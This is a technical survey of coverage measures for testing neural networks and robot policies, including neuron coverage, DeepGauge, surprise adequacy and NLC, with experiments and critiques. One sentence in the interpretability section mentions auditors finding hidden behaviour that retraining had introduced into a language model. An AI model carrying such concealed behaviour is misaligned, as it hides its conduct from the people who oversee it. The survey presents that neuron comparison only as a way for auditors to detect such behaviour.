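Neuron coverage can at least distinguish a small set of tests from a large one, which code coverage cannot do for a neural network. But the low figures depend partly on the threshold. A statement in a program has either run or not, whereas someone has to decide how active a neuron must be before it counts as covered. Pei and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. The coverage reached by a full test set also differs between networks. All 10,000 test images of digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the digit networks, while the full set of test PDFs covered 100% in the PDF networks.

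### Finer measures

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as a switch, although its output can take many values. Ma and colleagues divided up those values in *DeepGauge* (2018). Developers first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. For k-multisection coverage, they split the range between the two into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

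k-multisection coverage = (sections reached) / (k × number of neurons)

Two other DeepGauge measures concern outputs outside the recorded range. Neuron boundary coverage has two targets for each neuron, an output below its recorded minimum and an output above its recorded maximum. Strong neuron activation coverage has only the upper target. Both scores are the share of targets that the tests reach. Top-k neuron coverage ignores the ranges and is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

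Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the strictest of the code measures, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treated each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The main variant is sign-sign coverage, in which a neuron's sign is positive when it is on and negative when it is off. As *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the rule, each pair of neurons in adjacent layers needs two test inputs that show the first neuron affecting the second independently. Between those two inputs:

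- the first neuron changes sign
- no other neuron in its layer changes sign
- the second neuron, in the next layer, changes sign

The score is the share of pairs for which the tests include two such inputs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) lists three other variants, SV, VS and VV, which replace the change of sign with a large enough change in value in one or both layers.

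*Testing Deep Neural Networks* proves that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, but "independently" has a weaker meaning here than it does for code. A typical MC/DC test of a program keeps the values of the other conditions fixed, whereas a sign-sign test of a network only keeps the signs of the other neurons fixed. Their values may therefore change enough to flip the second neuron's sign without the change in the first.

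The finer measures also have far more targets. Neuron coverage has 384 targets in the two hidden layers of the ANYmal walking policy. K-multisection coverage has 384,000 with 1,000 sections per neuron, and sign-sign coverage has 32,768 between those two layers alone.

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compared tests with the training data instead. When a network processes an input, the outputs of its neurons form a list of numbers called an activation trace. The surprise of an input measures how unusual its trace is compared with those of the training data. One version estimates the density f of training traces around the new one and takes −log f, so a trace in an empty region scores high. Another version, for classifiers, is a ratio of two distances:

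surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of a different class. A high ratio means the input lies far from the training examples of its class, relative to the gap between classes.

To turn surprise into coverage, developers choose an upper limit and divide the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets:

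surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) / (number of buckets)

Kim set the upper limit because he wanted tests that were surprising, but not absurdly so. A picture of random noise is very surprising but not much use for testing a car.

### A full score for a faulty network

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and measures the distance to the wall on its left, x₁, and on its right, x₂. A network must output the size of the difference between them, capped at 5. Training has produced two hidden units, whose outputs the network adds together:

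h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The input (1, 0) makes h₁ equal to 1 and h₂ equal to 0, so the output is 1. The input (0, 1) does the reverse, and the output is again 1. Both answers are correct, and the two tests together switch on every neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%. But the input (9, 0) gives 9 instead of the required 5, because the network never learned the cap.

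A tester can also satisfy the finer measures without finding this fault. Suppose each hidden unit's output ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data, and a unit counts as on when its output is above zero. Each set of tests in the table then gets a full score, although the network answers every test correctly.

| Measure | Tests that give 100% | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
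| Top-1 neuron coverage | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| Sign-sign coverage | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4-multisection coverage | (1.5, 0), (2.5, 0), (3.5, 0), (0, 1.5), (0, 2.5), (0, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | (4.5, 0), (0, 4.5) | 4.5 |

Strong activation coverage comes closest, because it requires the tester to go outside the range of the training data. Neuron boundary coverage can never exceed 50% here, because a ReLU unit cannot output a value below zero, which makes half the targets unreachable. Surprise coverage would probably give (9, 0) a very high surprise score, but that score might exceed the upper limit, in which case the input would not count.

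Code coverage would not reveal a cap that a programmer had forgotten either. But if the programmer had put the cap in a separate branch, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have left that branch unexecuted, and an engineer would have known where to look. Neuron coverage can reveal the same gap in a hand-built network. An engineer could implement the cap with a third unit, max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 5), whose output the network subtracts. The same two tests would leave that unit off, and coverage of the three units would drop to two thirds. A trained network, however, usually has no single unit for the cap.

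### Experiments on robustness and faults

The corridor example shows only that a network can have a serious fault even when its tests get a full coverage score. Neuron coverage could still be useful if higher scores usually went with better tests or better networks, and several groups have checked whether they do.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues studied robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 11 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks including the originals. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

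They calculated each network's coverage on the original test images and compared it with estimates of its robustness. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. One robustness estimate, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an image that could make the network misclassify it. Between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. The only positive correlation was weak, and was for strong neuron activation coverage on the colour photographs.

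This comparison holds the tests fixed and varies the network, while a tester usually has one network and has to choose the tests. In a second analysis, closer to the tester's problem, Dong and colleagues looked at whether the added tests that raised coverage most also produced the largest gains in robustness after retraining. They found no such relationship for any of the measures, and for top-k coverage on the colour photographs the correlation was negative. They suggest this is because retraining can in effect produce a new network. They also warn that some of their correlations varied with the type of network.

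In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) kept the network fixed and varied the tests to find out whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. For each of six pairings of an image collection with a network, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then calculated seven coverage measures for each set and counted the faults it revealed.

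Counting faults in a neural network is difficult because there is no faulty line of code, and a hundred misread images may have the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misread images by their visual features and the kind of mistake, and counted each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time, then tested them on the rest of that group and on the other groups. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images in the same group right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups are imperfect, but they seem to reflect different causes.

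With seven measures, six combinations and five sizes there were 210 chances to find that higher coverage went with more faults. The team found a statistically significant positive correlation in 18 of them:

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage (density version) | 3 of 30 |
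| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage (distance version) | 0 of 30 |
| Geometric diversity (not a coverage measure) | 30 of 30 |

Chance alone would produce about five positive results in 210 independent tests, so the 18 may reflect a weak relationship, but one far too unreliable for a tester deciding which test set to trust. The team also wanted to include sign-sign coverage, but could not reproduce the published results on one network and ran into errors on the others.

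Geometric diversity, in the last row, does not use the tested network at all. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a list of features, and the score is the squared volume that these lists span:

diversity = det(V·Vᵀ)

V is the table of features with one row per image, and det is the determinant. The rows for similar images point in similar directions, so they span little volume. The score's correlations with faults were modest, mostly around 0.3, but they appeared in every setting. The score is better for choosing test images than any of the seven coverage measures. But it cannot replace structural coverage, because it is calculated without looking at the network and so cannot show that some part of it is untested.

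*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) is an influential critique. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, summarise its finding as a warning that raising neuron coverage can be counterproductive, since the generated inputs may look less natural and coverage may even correlate negatively with fault detection. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) treats the critique as a refutation of neuron coverage as a measure of diversity. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that coverage was neither effective nor efficient for deciding which tests to run first, though the paper also promotes its own method.

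The early results had looked better partly because most researchers tested the measures using adversarial examples as the faults, and these tend to produce unusual activations. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but no significant correlation for natural images. A robot is much more likely to encounter glare or an odd viewing angle than an image optimised to cause an error.

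### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Even if the final score means little, coverage might help a program decide which test to try next. DeepXplore was built for this purpose. It needed an oracle that did not depend on people labelling images, so Pei and colleagues used several networks trained for the same task and treated any disagreement as a likely error. The program starts from an image x that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, and one neuron that no test has yet switched on, then changes the image in small steps to increase

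(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (network j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of the chosen neuron)

The first two terms favour images on which network j disagrees with the rest, and the last favours images that add coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Restrictions keep the images realistic, for example by allowing only changes in brightness, or small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. One steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. From 2,000 starting images, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. The program cannot find mistakes that all the networks share.

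These results show that the search works, but not that neuron coverage is the reason. To test that, Pei and colleagues ran the digit experiment three times with the coverage term and three times without it. With the term, the altered images were 7% to 30% further from their originals, and there were 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. They consider this worthwhile because many disagreements are near-copies with the same cause. However, they measured diversity as each new image's distance from its original, so images could all move a long way in the same direction and still score well.

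A simpler experiment gives neuron coverage better support. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had 46. A new kind of input therefore tends to activate new neurons, which gives some reason to expect that a program searching for new neurons will find new kinds of input.

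*RobOT* (2021) describes two other tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, that similarly use the finer DeepGauge measures to guide how they alter inputs. Retraining on the resulting tests can also improve accuracy. Pei and colleagues found accuracy 1 to 3 percentage points higher than after retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images. Kim reported that choosing retraining inputs by their surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by 77.5% in the best case among several systems.

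*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* instead argues that these measures are more likely to enter certification procedures because they resemble the established ones for software. Regulators might accept a measure more easily because of this resemblance, but it is not evidence that the measure works.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that classify single images. The evidence for trained control policies is less encouraging, since the fuzzer MDPFuzz usually found more faults without its coverage score, although that score counted states rather than neurons.

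### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted much of the criticism and tried to design a better measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. They argued that comparing a neuron to a program statement was a mistake, because a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, while a statement that has not run cannot. Neurons in a layer also work together, so counting them one at a time loses information. In a small network they trained on digits, images of the digit 1 were enough to switch on both neurons in a layer, so images of the other nine digits could not increase that layer's neuron coverage.

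They set out eight requirements for a coverage measure. Four concern what it should describe, namely the exact output of each neuron, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs, and how densely those outputs cluster. The other four are more practical. The measure should be able to use information from the training data, run efficiently on graphics processors, take little computation to update after each test, and need no hand-picked settings. The last requirement addresses a weakness they found in earlier measures, whose scores were highly sensitive to settings such as the threshold.

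Their measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean, so it is large when the tests produce widely spread outputs. The covariance of two neurons measures how far their outputs rise and fall together. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m²:

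NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC tracked the diversity and fault-finding ability of test sets better than earlier measures. They also report that a fuzzer guided by NLC found more errors and more varied ones, and generated more natural-looking inputs.

Jinhan Kim, who proposed surprise adequacy in 2018, and four colleagues published the critical review of NLC at the same conference in 2026. Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score, even for a single neuron. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Now add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5. The variance drops to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the score falls by more than a third, even though the new tests may include important borderline cases.

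Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem and chose to update the score only when a new test raises it. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the program ignores the other two tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5 after the larger outputs.

To check whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On the much larger ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. A fuzzer could probably tolerate these differences, but they are awkward for evidence in a safety case, where two engineers who run the same tests should get the same number.

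They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total score in every case, although the measure was meant to describe every layer. Outputs in different layers have different scales, so the layer with the largest numbers dominates a plain sum. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, much as code coverage tools report each file.

Adding up absolute values also discards most of the information about how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues compare two covariance tables for three neurons. In one, the first neuron is correlated with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third are correlated. The entries add up to 16 in both tables, so NLC does not distinguish the two patterns. They suggest using the determinant instead, as geometric diversity does, which gives 56 for one table and 48 for the other. They acknowledge that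 this would not fix NLC's more basic problems.

### What a coverage criterion needs

Kim and colleagues trace those problems to three properties that ordinary code coverage has and NLC lacks.

- **It never falls as tests are added.** If test set X is part of a larger set Y, the coverage of X must be no higher than that of Y.
- **It ignores order.** The same tests give the same score however someone arranges them.
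- **It has a known upper limit.** Without one there is no percentage, and a tester cannot use the score to decide when to stop.

Statement coverage has all three because a program has a fixed list of statements, and each new test can only add to those already covered. Neuron coverage, the DeepGauge measures and surprise coverage have them for the same reason, with neurons, sections or buckets in place of statements. A program's code determines its list of statements, but for a network a researcher has to choose a threshold, a number of sections or an upper limit, and a different choice gives a different score for the same tests.

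Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid such choices, but lost the fixed list by doing so. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a measure could work with continuous outputs and still have the three properties. They think a measure based on volume might never decrease and might not depend on order, but it would take a lot of computation and be hard to express as a percentage.

The three properties are necessary but far from sufficient. Neuron coverage has all of them, and the faulty corridor network still got a full score.

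Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers have judged these measures. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than an ordinary test set because it reveals more faults. But a test set of only rare, difficult cases may reveal many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested, and a good coverage measure should then give it a low score. In conventional software, too, a single test that exposes a bug covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass.

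Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than slightly altered ones that the network still classified as before, since the altered images revealed no errors. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 networks that had deliberately injected faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty networks and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

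Defenders of neuron coverage can use this distinction to answer the correlation studies, because a low correlation with faults does not by itself disqualify a coverage measure. But they would still have to show that an inactive neuron can lead an engineer to a missing test or an unintended function, as an unexecuted line of code can, and none of these experiments tested whether it can.

For future comparisons, Kim and colleagues propose building a series of test sets, each containing the one before, so that their correct order is indisputable. They would then check how strongly each measure responds as the sets grow. They would also judge measures against many kinds of fault, preferably real ones that developers have made. In 2026 there was still no comprehensive collection of real faults, so they recommend using injected faults for now.

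## Why code coverage has no accepted equivalent for neural networks

Neuron coverage gives testers a fixed list of targets, as code coverage does, but experiments found little connection between its scores and the faults that a test set reveals. There are several explanations for why no such measure has caught on, but some also apply to written code, where engineers accept code coverage anyway. Each explanation therefore has to be checked against ordinary software to see whether it identifies a real difference.

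### A gap in code has a meaning

Suppose a delivery robot's program contains the line "if a person is closer than 0.5 metres, stop", and no test triggers the stop. An engineer can trace the line to a requirement and add a test with a person 0.4 metres away. If no requirement calls for the line, the engineer can investigate why.

If a unit in a trained policy never switches on during the tests, a tester can search for an input that switches it on, as DeepXplore did. But nobody decided what the unit was for, and no requirement gives an expected result for that input or a reason to think the robot will ever encounter it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, applies the aviation objection to the network as well as its source code, arguing that layers, neurons and weights are not design choices that anyone can trace to specific requirements. Cofer adds that structural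 coverage cannot detect missing requirements or insufficient data.

Neuron coverage also depends on details that have no effect on what the robot does. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change exactly. If the unit's highest output during the tests was 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75, the unit counts as uncovered before the change and covered after it, although the network gives the same answer to every input. Programmers can also rewrite a decision so that it needs fewer tests, but a reviewer can see that in the source code. In a neural network, training settles on one of infinitely many equivalent scalings without anyone choosing it.

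Developers can delete an inactive neuron, much like dead code, if a proof shows that no permitted input can switch it on. This saves memory but does not make the robot any safer.

### Faults that leave no gap

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After the model was trained on demonstrations, the arm put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When the team moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm dropped the soup on the floor. In the training data, particular objects appeared in particular locations, so the network could do well by learning the locations.

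The soup fell because of what the demonstrations had left out. No part of the network was missing or idle, so a coverage tool would have had no unexecuted part to report. Coverage would also miss a badly chosen reward, because every unit in the resulting policy does what training rewarded.

Code coverage also misses omissions, but tests of the detailed requirements catch many of them. For the robot arm, the written requirement might be only "put the named object in the basket", with the demonstrations supplying all the detail. An engineer then has no document to check the demonstrations against. This is a strong argument against looking for such faults inside the network, but gaps in the data and the test conditions might still be measurable.

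### Counting on/off patterns

Single neurons may be too coarse a unit of coverage. ReLU networks have a finer one, the pattern of which neurons are on and which are off. While the pattern stays the same, the same neurons pass on their weighted sums and the rest output zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A pattern is therefore somewhat like a path through a program, and testers could try to cover every pattern.

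A network with N units has 2ᴺ conceivable on/off patterns. A ReLU network with 384 hidden units, the size of the ANYmal walking policy, has about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Most can never occur. In the corridor network, one unit is on only when the left wall is further away and the other only when the right wall is, so they are never on together. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six units in which only 7 of the 64 patterns occur.

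The reason is geometric. With two inputs, every possible input is a point on a plane, and each first-layer unit draws a straight line across it, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. A few hundred lines cannot cut a plane into anything like 10¹¹⁵ pieces. For a single layer of m units with n inputs, the number of pieces is

patterns = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. The formula assumes that the boundaries have no special alignment, such as two parallel lines. When m is much larger than n, the total is close to mⁿ/n!.

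Deeper networks can in principle have far more activation patterns. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that, under reasonable conditions on random weights, the average number of patterns grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power n, where n is the input dimension. In their experiments with handwritten digits, training barely changed the number of patterns.

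The table applies the single-layer formula to 384 units.

| Inputs | Patterns that can occur |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73,921 |
| 5 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 45 (as in the state of ANYmal D) | about 10⁵⁹ |
| 784 (a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels) | about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, which is all of them |

Once a network has at least as many inputs as units, the geometry no longer rules out any patterns, and even a tiny camera image has hundreds of inputs. Realistic images are only a small part of all possible combinations of pixels, so a camera would produce fewer patterns than the table suggests, but still far too many to test. Hanin and Rolnick counted the patterns among all weighted mixtures of two training images and found that, for each pair, the number was about half the square of the number of units. At that rate, a vision network with 10,000 units would have 50 million patterns for the mixtures of a single pair.

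Testers would also need the total number of regions to calculate a percentage. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that no efficient method works for every such network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The single-layer formula does not solve this problem, because some networks have aligned boundaries. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough approximation is intractable in general. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, and their six-unit example has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition.

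Small networks are an exception, because all their activation patterns can be enumerated. The method in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts from one input, calculates the region of inputs that produce the same activation pattern, and crosses each boundary into the neighbouring regions until it has visited them all.

The number of possible cases does not by itself explain why neural networks lack a coverage measure. A program with 384 independent "if" statements in a row has 2³⁸⁴ paths, so engineers cover its branches instead. They can do this because a branch is still a meaningful unit of the program, though coarser than a path.

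Even tests that covered every pattern could miss faults. The inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover all three patterns of the corridor network but do not reveal its missing cap. The input (9, 0), which gives 9 instead of 5, has the same pattern as (1, 0). An engineer could find the fault by reading off the formula for that region, x₁ − x₂, and calculating its largest value. The pattern is useful here because it lets the engineer check every input in the region at once, which a test cannot do.

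### Running a faulty part may not expose the fault

Even a test that runs a faulty line of code can easily pass. The software researcher Voas described why in a model that *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) summarises as three probabilities:

- **Execution:** the test runs the part of the program in question.
- **Infection:** running it changes the program's internal data.
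- **Propagation:** the changed data affect the output.

Take the earlier program that switches its output on above 10,000 feet instead of 2,500, and suppose that the output sounds an alarm only when the landing gear is down. The program checks the altitude every time, and the tests use altitudes spread evenly from 0 to 40,000 feet, with the gear down in one test out of ten. All the tests execute the faulty comparison. It gives the wrong result only between 2,500 and 10,000 feet, which is 18.75% of the tests, and the error reaches the alarm only when the gear is down. The chance that a test exposes the fault is

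1 × 0.1875 × 0.1 = 0.019

or about 2%, although the first test already covered the faulty line.

For a neural network, the execution probability is always 1, because every input goes through every weight. Infection is hard even to define, because a weight has no correct value to compare it with. Propagation is uncertain because a unit that is off blocks small changes in its inputs, and in a closed loop the robot may correct a small error before anyone can see it. Neuron coverage is slightly better than statement coverage here, because a unit that is on can pass a change forward.

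The same limit applies to measures that count operating conditions without examining the network. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that a test in each bin of an operational design domain (ODD) meets only the execution condition.

Engineers accept code coverage and reject neuron coverage because they can find a reason for each item that code coverage lists as missed, but not for the items that neuron coverage lists. Voas's model does not explain this difference.

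### Tests without a known right answer

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes a later version of the model, whose fourth condition is that the test oracle must reveal the failure.

It is easy to tell when a robot has spilled soup, but there is no single correct way to make each arm movement or, for a walking robot, each footstep. Coverage would require judging these individual movements, because a neuron switches on or off at a particular moment. A tester who finds a state that activates a neuron that earlier tests had not activated would have to judge the robot's action in that state, and the requirements seldom say what that action should be.

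Still, the missing oracle cannot be the main reason that no coverage measure has become established. Image classifiers have labels as an oracle, and neuron coverage did poorly there too. Testers can also use partial oracles for robots, such as a torque limit or a second policy that succeeds in the same conditions. The lack of a full oracle makes robots harder to test whether or not anyone measures coverage.

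### If engineers could read the neurons

The strongest of these arguments is that a gap in neuron coverage has no meaning, but it assumes that nobody knows what a neuron does. Research on language models challenged that assumption in late 2026. The standard view, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presented that November, is that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron helps represent two or more distinct concepts.

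In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. Cammarata looked at each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is meant by "one thing".

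Two papers that November supported the general claim:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, generated short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage or whether the passage was random text. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.
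- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If this held for robots, an engineer could use coverage gaps to decide which tests to add, such as one with a wet floor if no test had activated the "wet floor" neuron. Neurons might also help to expose functions that nobody intended. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained language model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that the retraining had introduced. This method needs an earlier version of the model without that behaviour, which developers may not have.

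Other work from the same month suggests that interpreting a network one neuron at a time would be difficult. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment they process. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would report as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer, and two standard ways of disabling neurons disagreed completely about the same neurons. An engineer therefore could not assume that one inactive neuron corresponds to one untested function.

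There is less evidence for robot policies, and the clearest comes from a toy problem. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) matched neurons in a simulated moon lander's network with logical formulas about the lander's state. The score for each match was the number of states where the neuron was on and the formula was true, divided by the number where at least one of these held. One neuron scored 0.984 for "left leg down and right leg down". If tests never switched that neuron on, the engineer would know that the tests had never included a landing.

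But Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons active in fewer than 5% of the sampled states, so the study does not show whether rarely active neurons have functions that people can interpret. Tests are most likely to miss these neurons. The matches also got worse as the layers got wider. To check one explanation, the team moved the lander from the right of the pad to the left. The neuron for "right of the pad" became inactive and the lander switched engines. This is weak evidence that the neuron caused the switch, because moving the lander also changed the inputs to every other neuron.

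*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found that a policy for the simulated runner HalfCheetah had learned a roughly repeating sequence of phases that people can interpret. The transitions between these phases are perhaps the closest thing a trained gait has to branches in a program.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) begin as models of images and language, and they keep much of what they learned after robot training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that robot training repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions, and that many of the others represent clear concepts. A simulated arm moved 28% further on average when the team turned up neurons associated with "fast" rather than "slow". They also steered a real arm the same way.

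A concept that can be read from a network's activity may still not determine where the robot's arm goes. Grant and colleagues recorded the internal activity of a VLA called π0.5 during one task, then copied it into the part of the model that generates movements while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. If the activity had represented the task, the arm should have reached for the right object in the new scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, it repeated the old movement. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%. In π0.5 at least, a "basket" neuron could be active while the arm reaches for where the basket used to be.

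Even perfectly readable neurons would represent only what a network has learned. If the basket never moved in the training demonstrations, nothing in training would lead the network to develop a neuron for "the basket has moved", so neuron coverage would not reveal that demonstrations with a moved basket were missing.

### Counting situations instead of neurons

In the presentation *Assured Autonomy: Problems and Possible Solutions*, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend that testers look directly for missing conditions. They consider MC/DC unusable for neural networks and neuron coverage too indirect, and they measure combinations of input conditions instead.

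Their example has four factors with two values each and a set of four tests. The factors could be these for a delivery robot:

| Test | Rain | Dark | Person nearby | Carrying a load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations in total. The tests include 19 of them, so pairwise coverage is 19/24, or 79%. The five missing combinations include rain in the dark and rain with a person nearby. Two more tests would cover all five: one in the dark and rain with no person and no load, and one in daylight and rain with a person and a load. The resulting six tests would cover every pair of values, while testing every combination of all four factors would take 16.

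This measure uses a finite list of combinations, and each gap describes a situation that an engineer can test. It can also reveal gaps in training data. Kuhn and colleagues compared two sets of satellite images for training a network to spot aeroplanes, with 21,151 images from southern California and 10,849 from northern California. A network trained on the southern set did worse on the northern set, but there was no such drop when the sets were swapped. They described the images by 12 features with three ranges each and checked which pairs of values appeared in each set. Of the pairs in the northern set, 12% never appeared in the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. This fits the result well, but it is a single case explained afterwards, and they describe further experiments as planned.

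People still have to choose the factors. If nobody lists the position of the basket, the tests can cover every pair without moving it. Some failures need three or more conditions at once, as in the presentation's driving example, which involved rain, a shifting car and low sun. Twelve features with three ranges each give 594 pairs of values, 5,940 triples and 531,441 full combinations. Kuhn and colleagues treat tested combinations as ones for which the code works, which assumes too much for a network, because a test on one rainy night with one person leaves out nearly all the other distances, puddles and raincoats that fit the same description.

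A list of factors also captures little of how objects relate to each other or the order of events. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose measuring coverage of a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their properties, their relations and how these change. Cofer had already asked in 2023 whether developers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space" to judge whether training data are complete. With a symbolic model, a tester could specify a scenario, such as a person stepping out from behind a van while the robot is turning, and check whether any test has included it. Zheng and colleagues would also count known hazards and conditions close to the limits of what the system can handle.

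The proposal is a research agenda and presents no experiments showing that higher coverage of this kind finds more faults. It also again produces too many cases to test. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and if each pair can be near or far, there are 2⁴⁵ arrangements, or about 35 trillion, before removing the impossible ones. Testers would have to cover smaller groups of relations instead, as they do with factors.

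The symbolic model can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between what sensors measure and what the symbols mean is often incomplete in open environments. If the perception network mistakes a person for a post, the log will record a test with a post. A simulator avoids this error because it has a record of every object and its location, but it contains only the objects its developers included. Zheng and colleagues suggest using large AI models to draft the requirements and test oracles and checking the drafts independently, though someone still has to decide what the robot should do in each situation.

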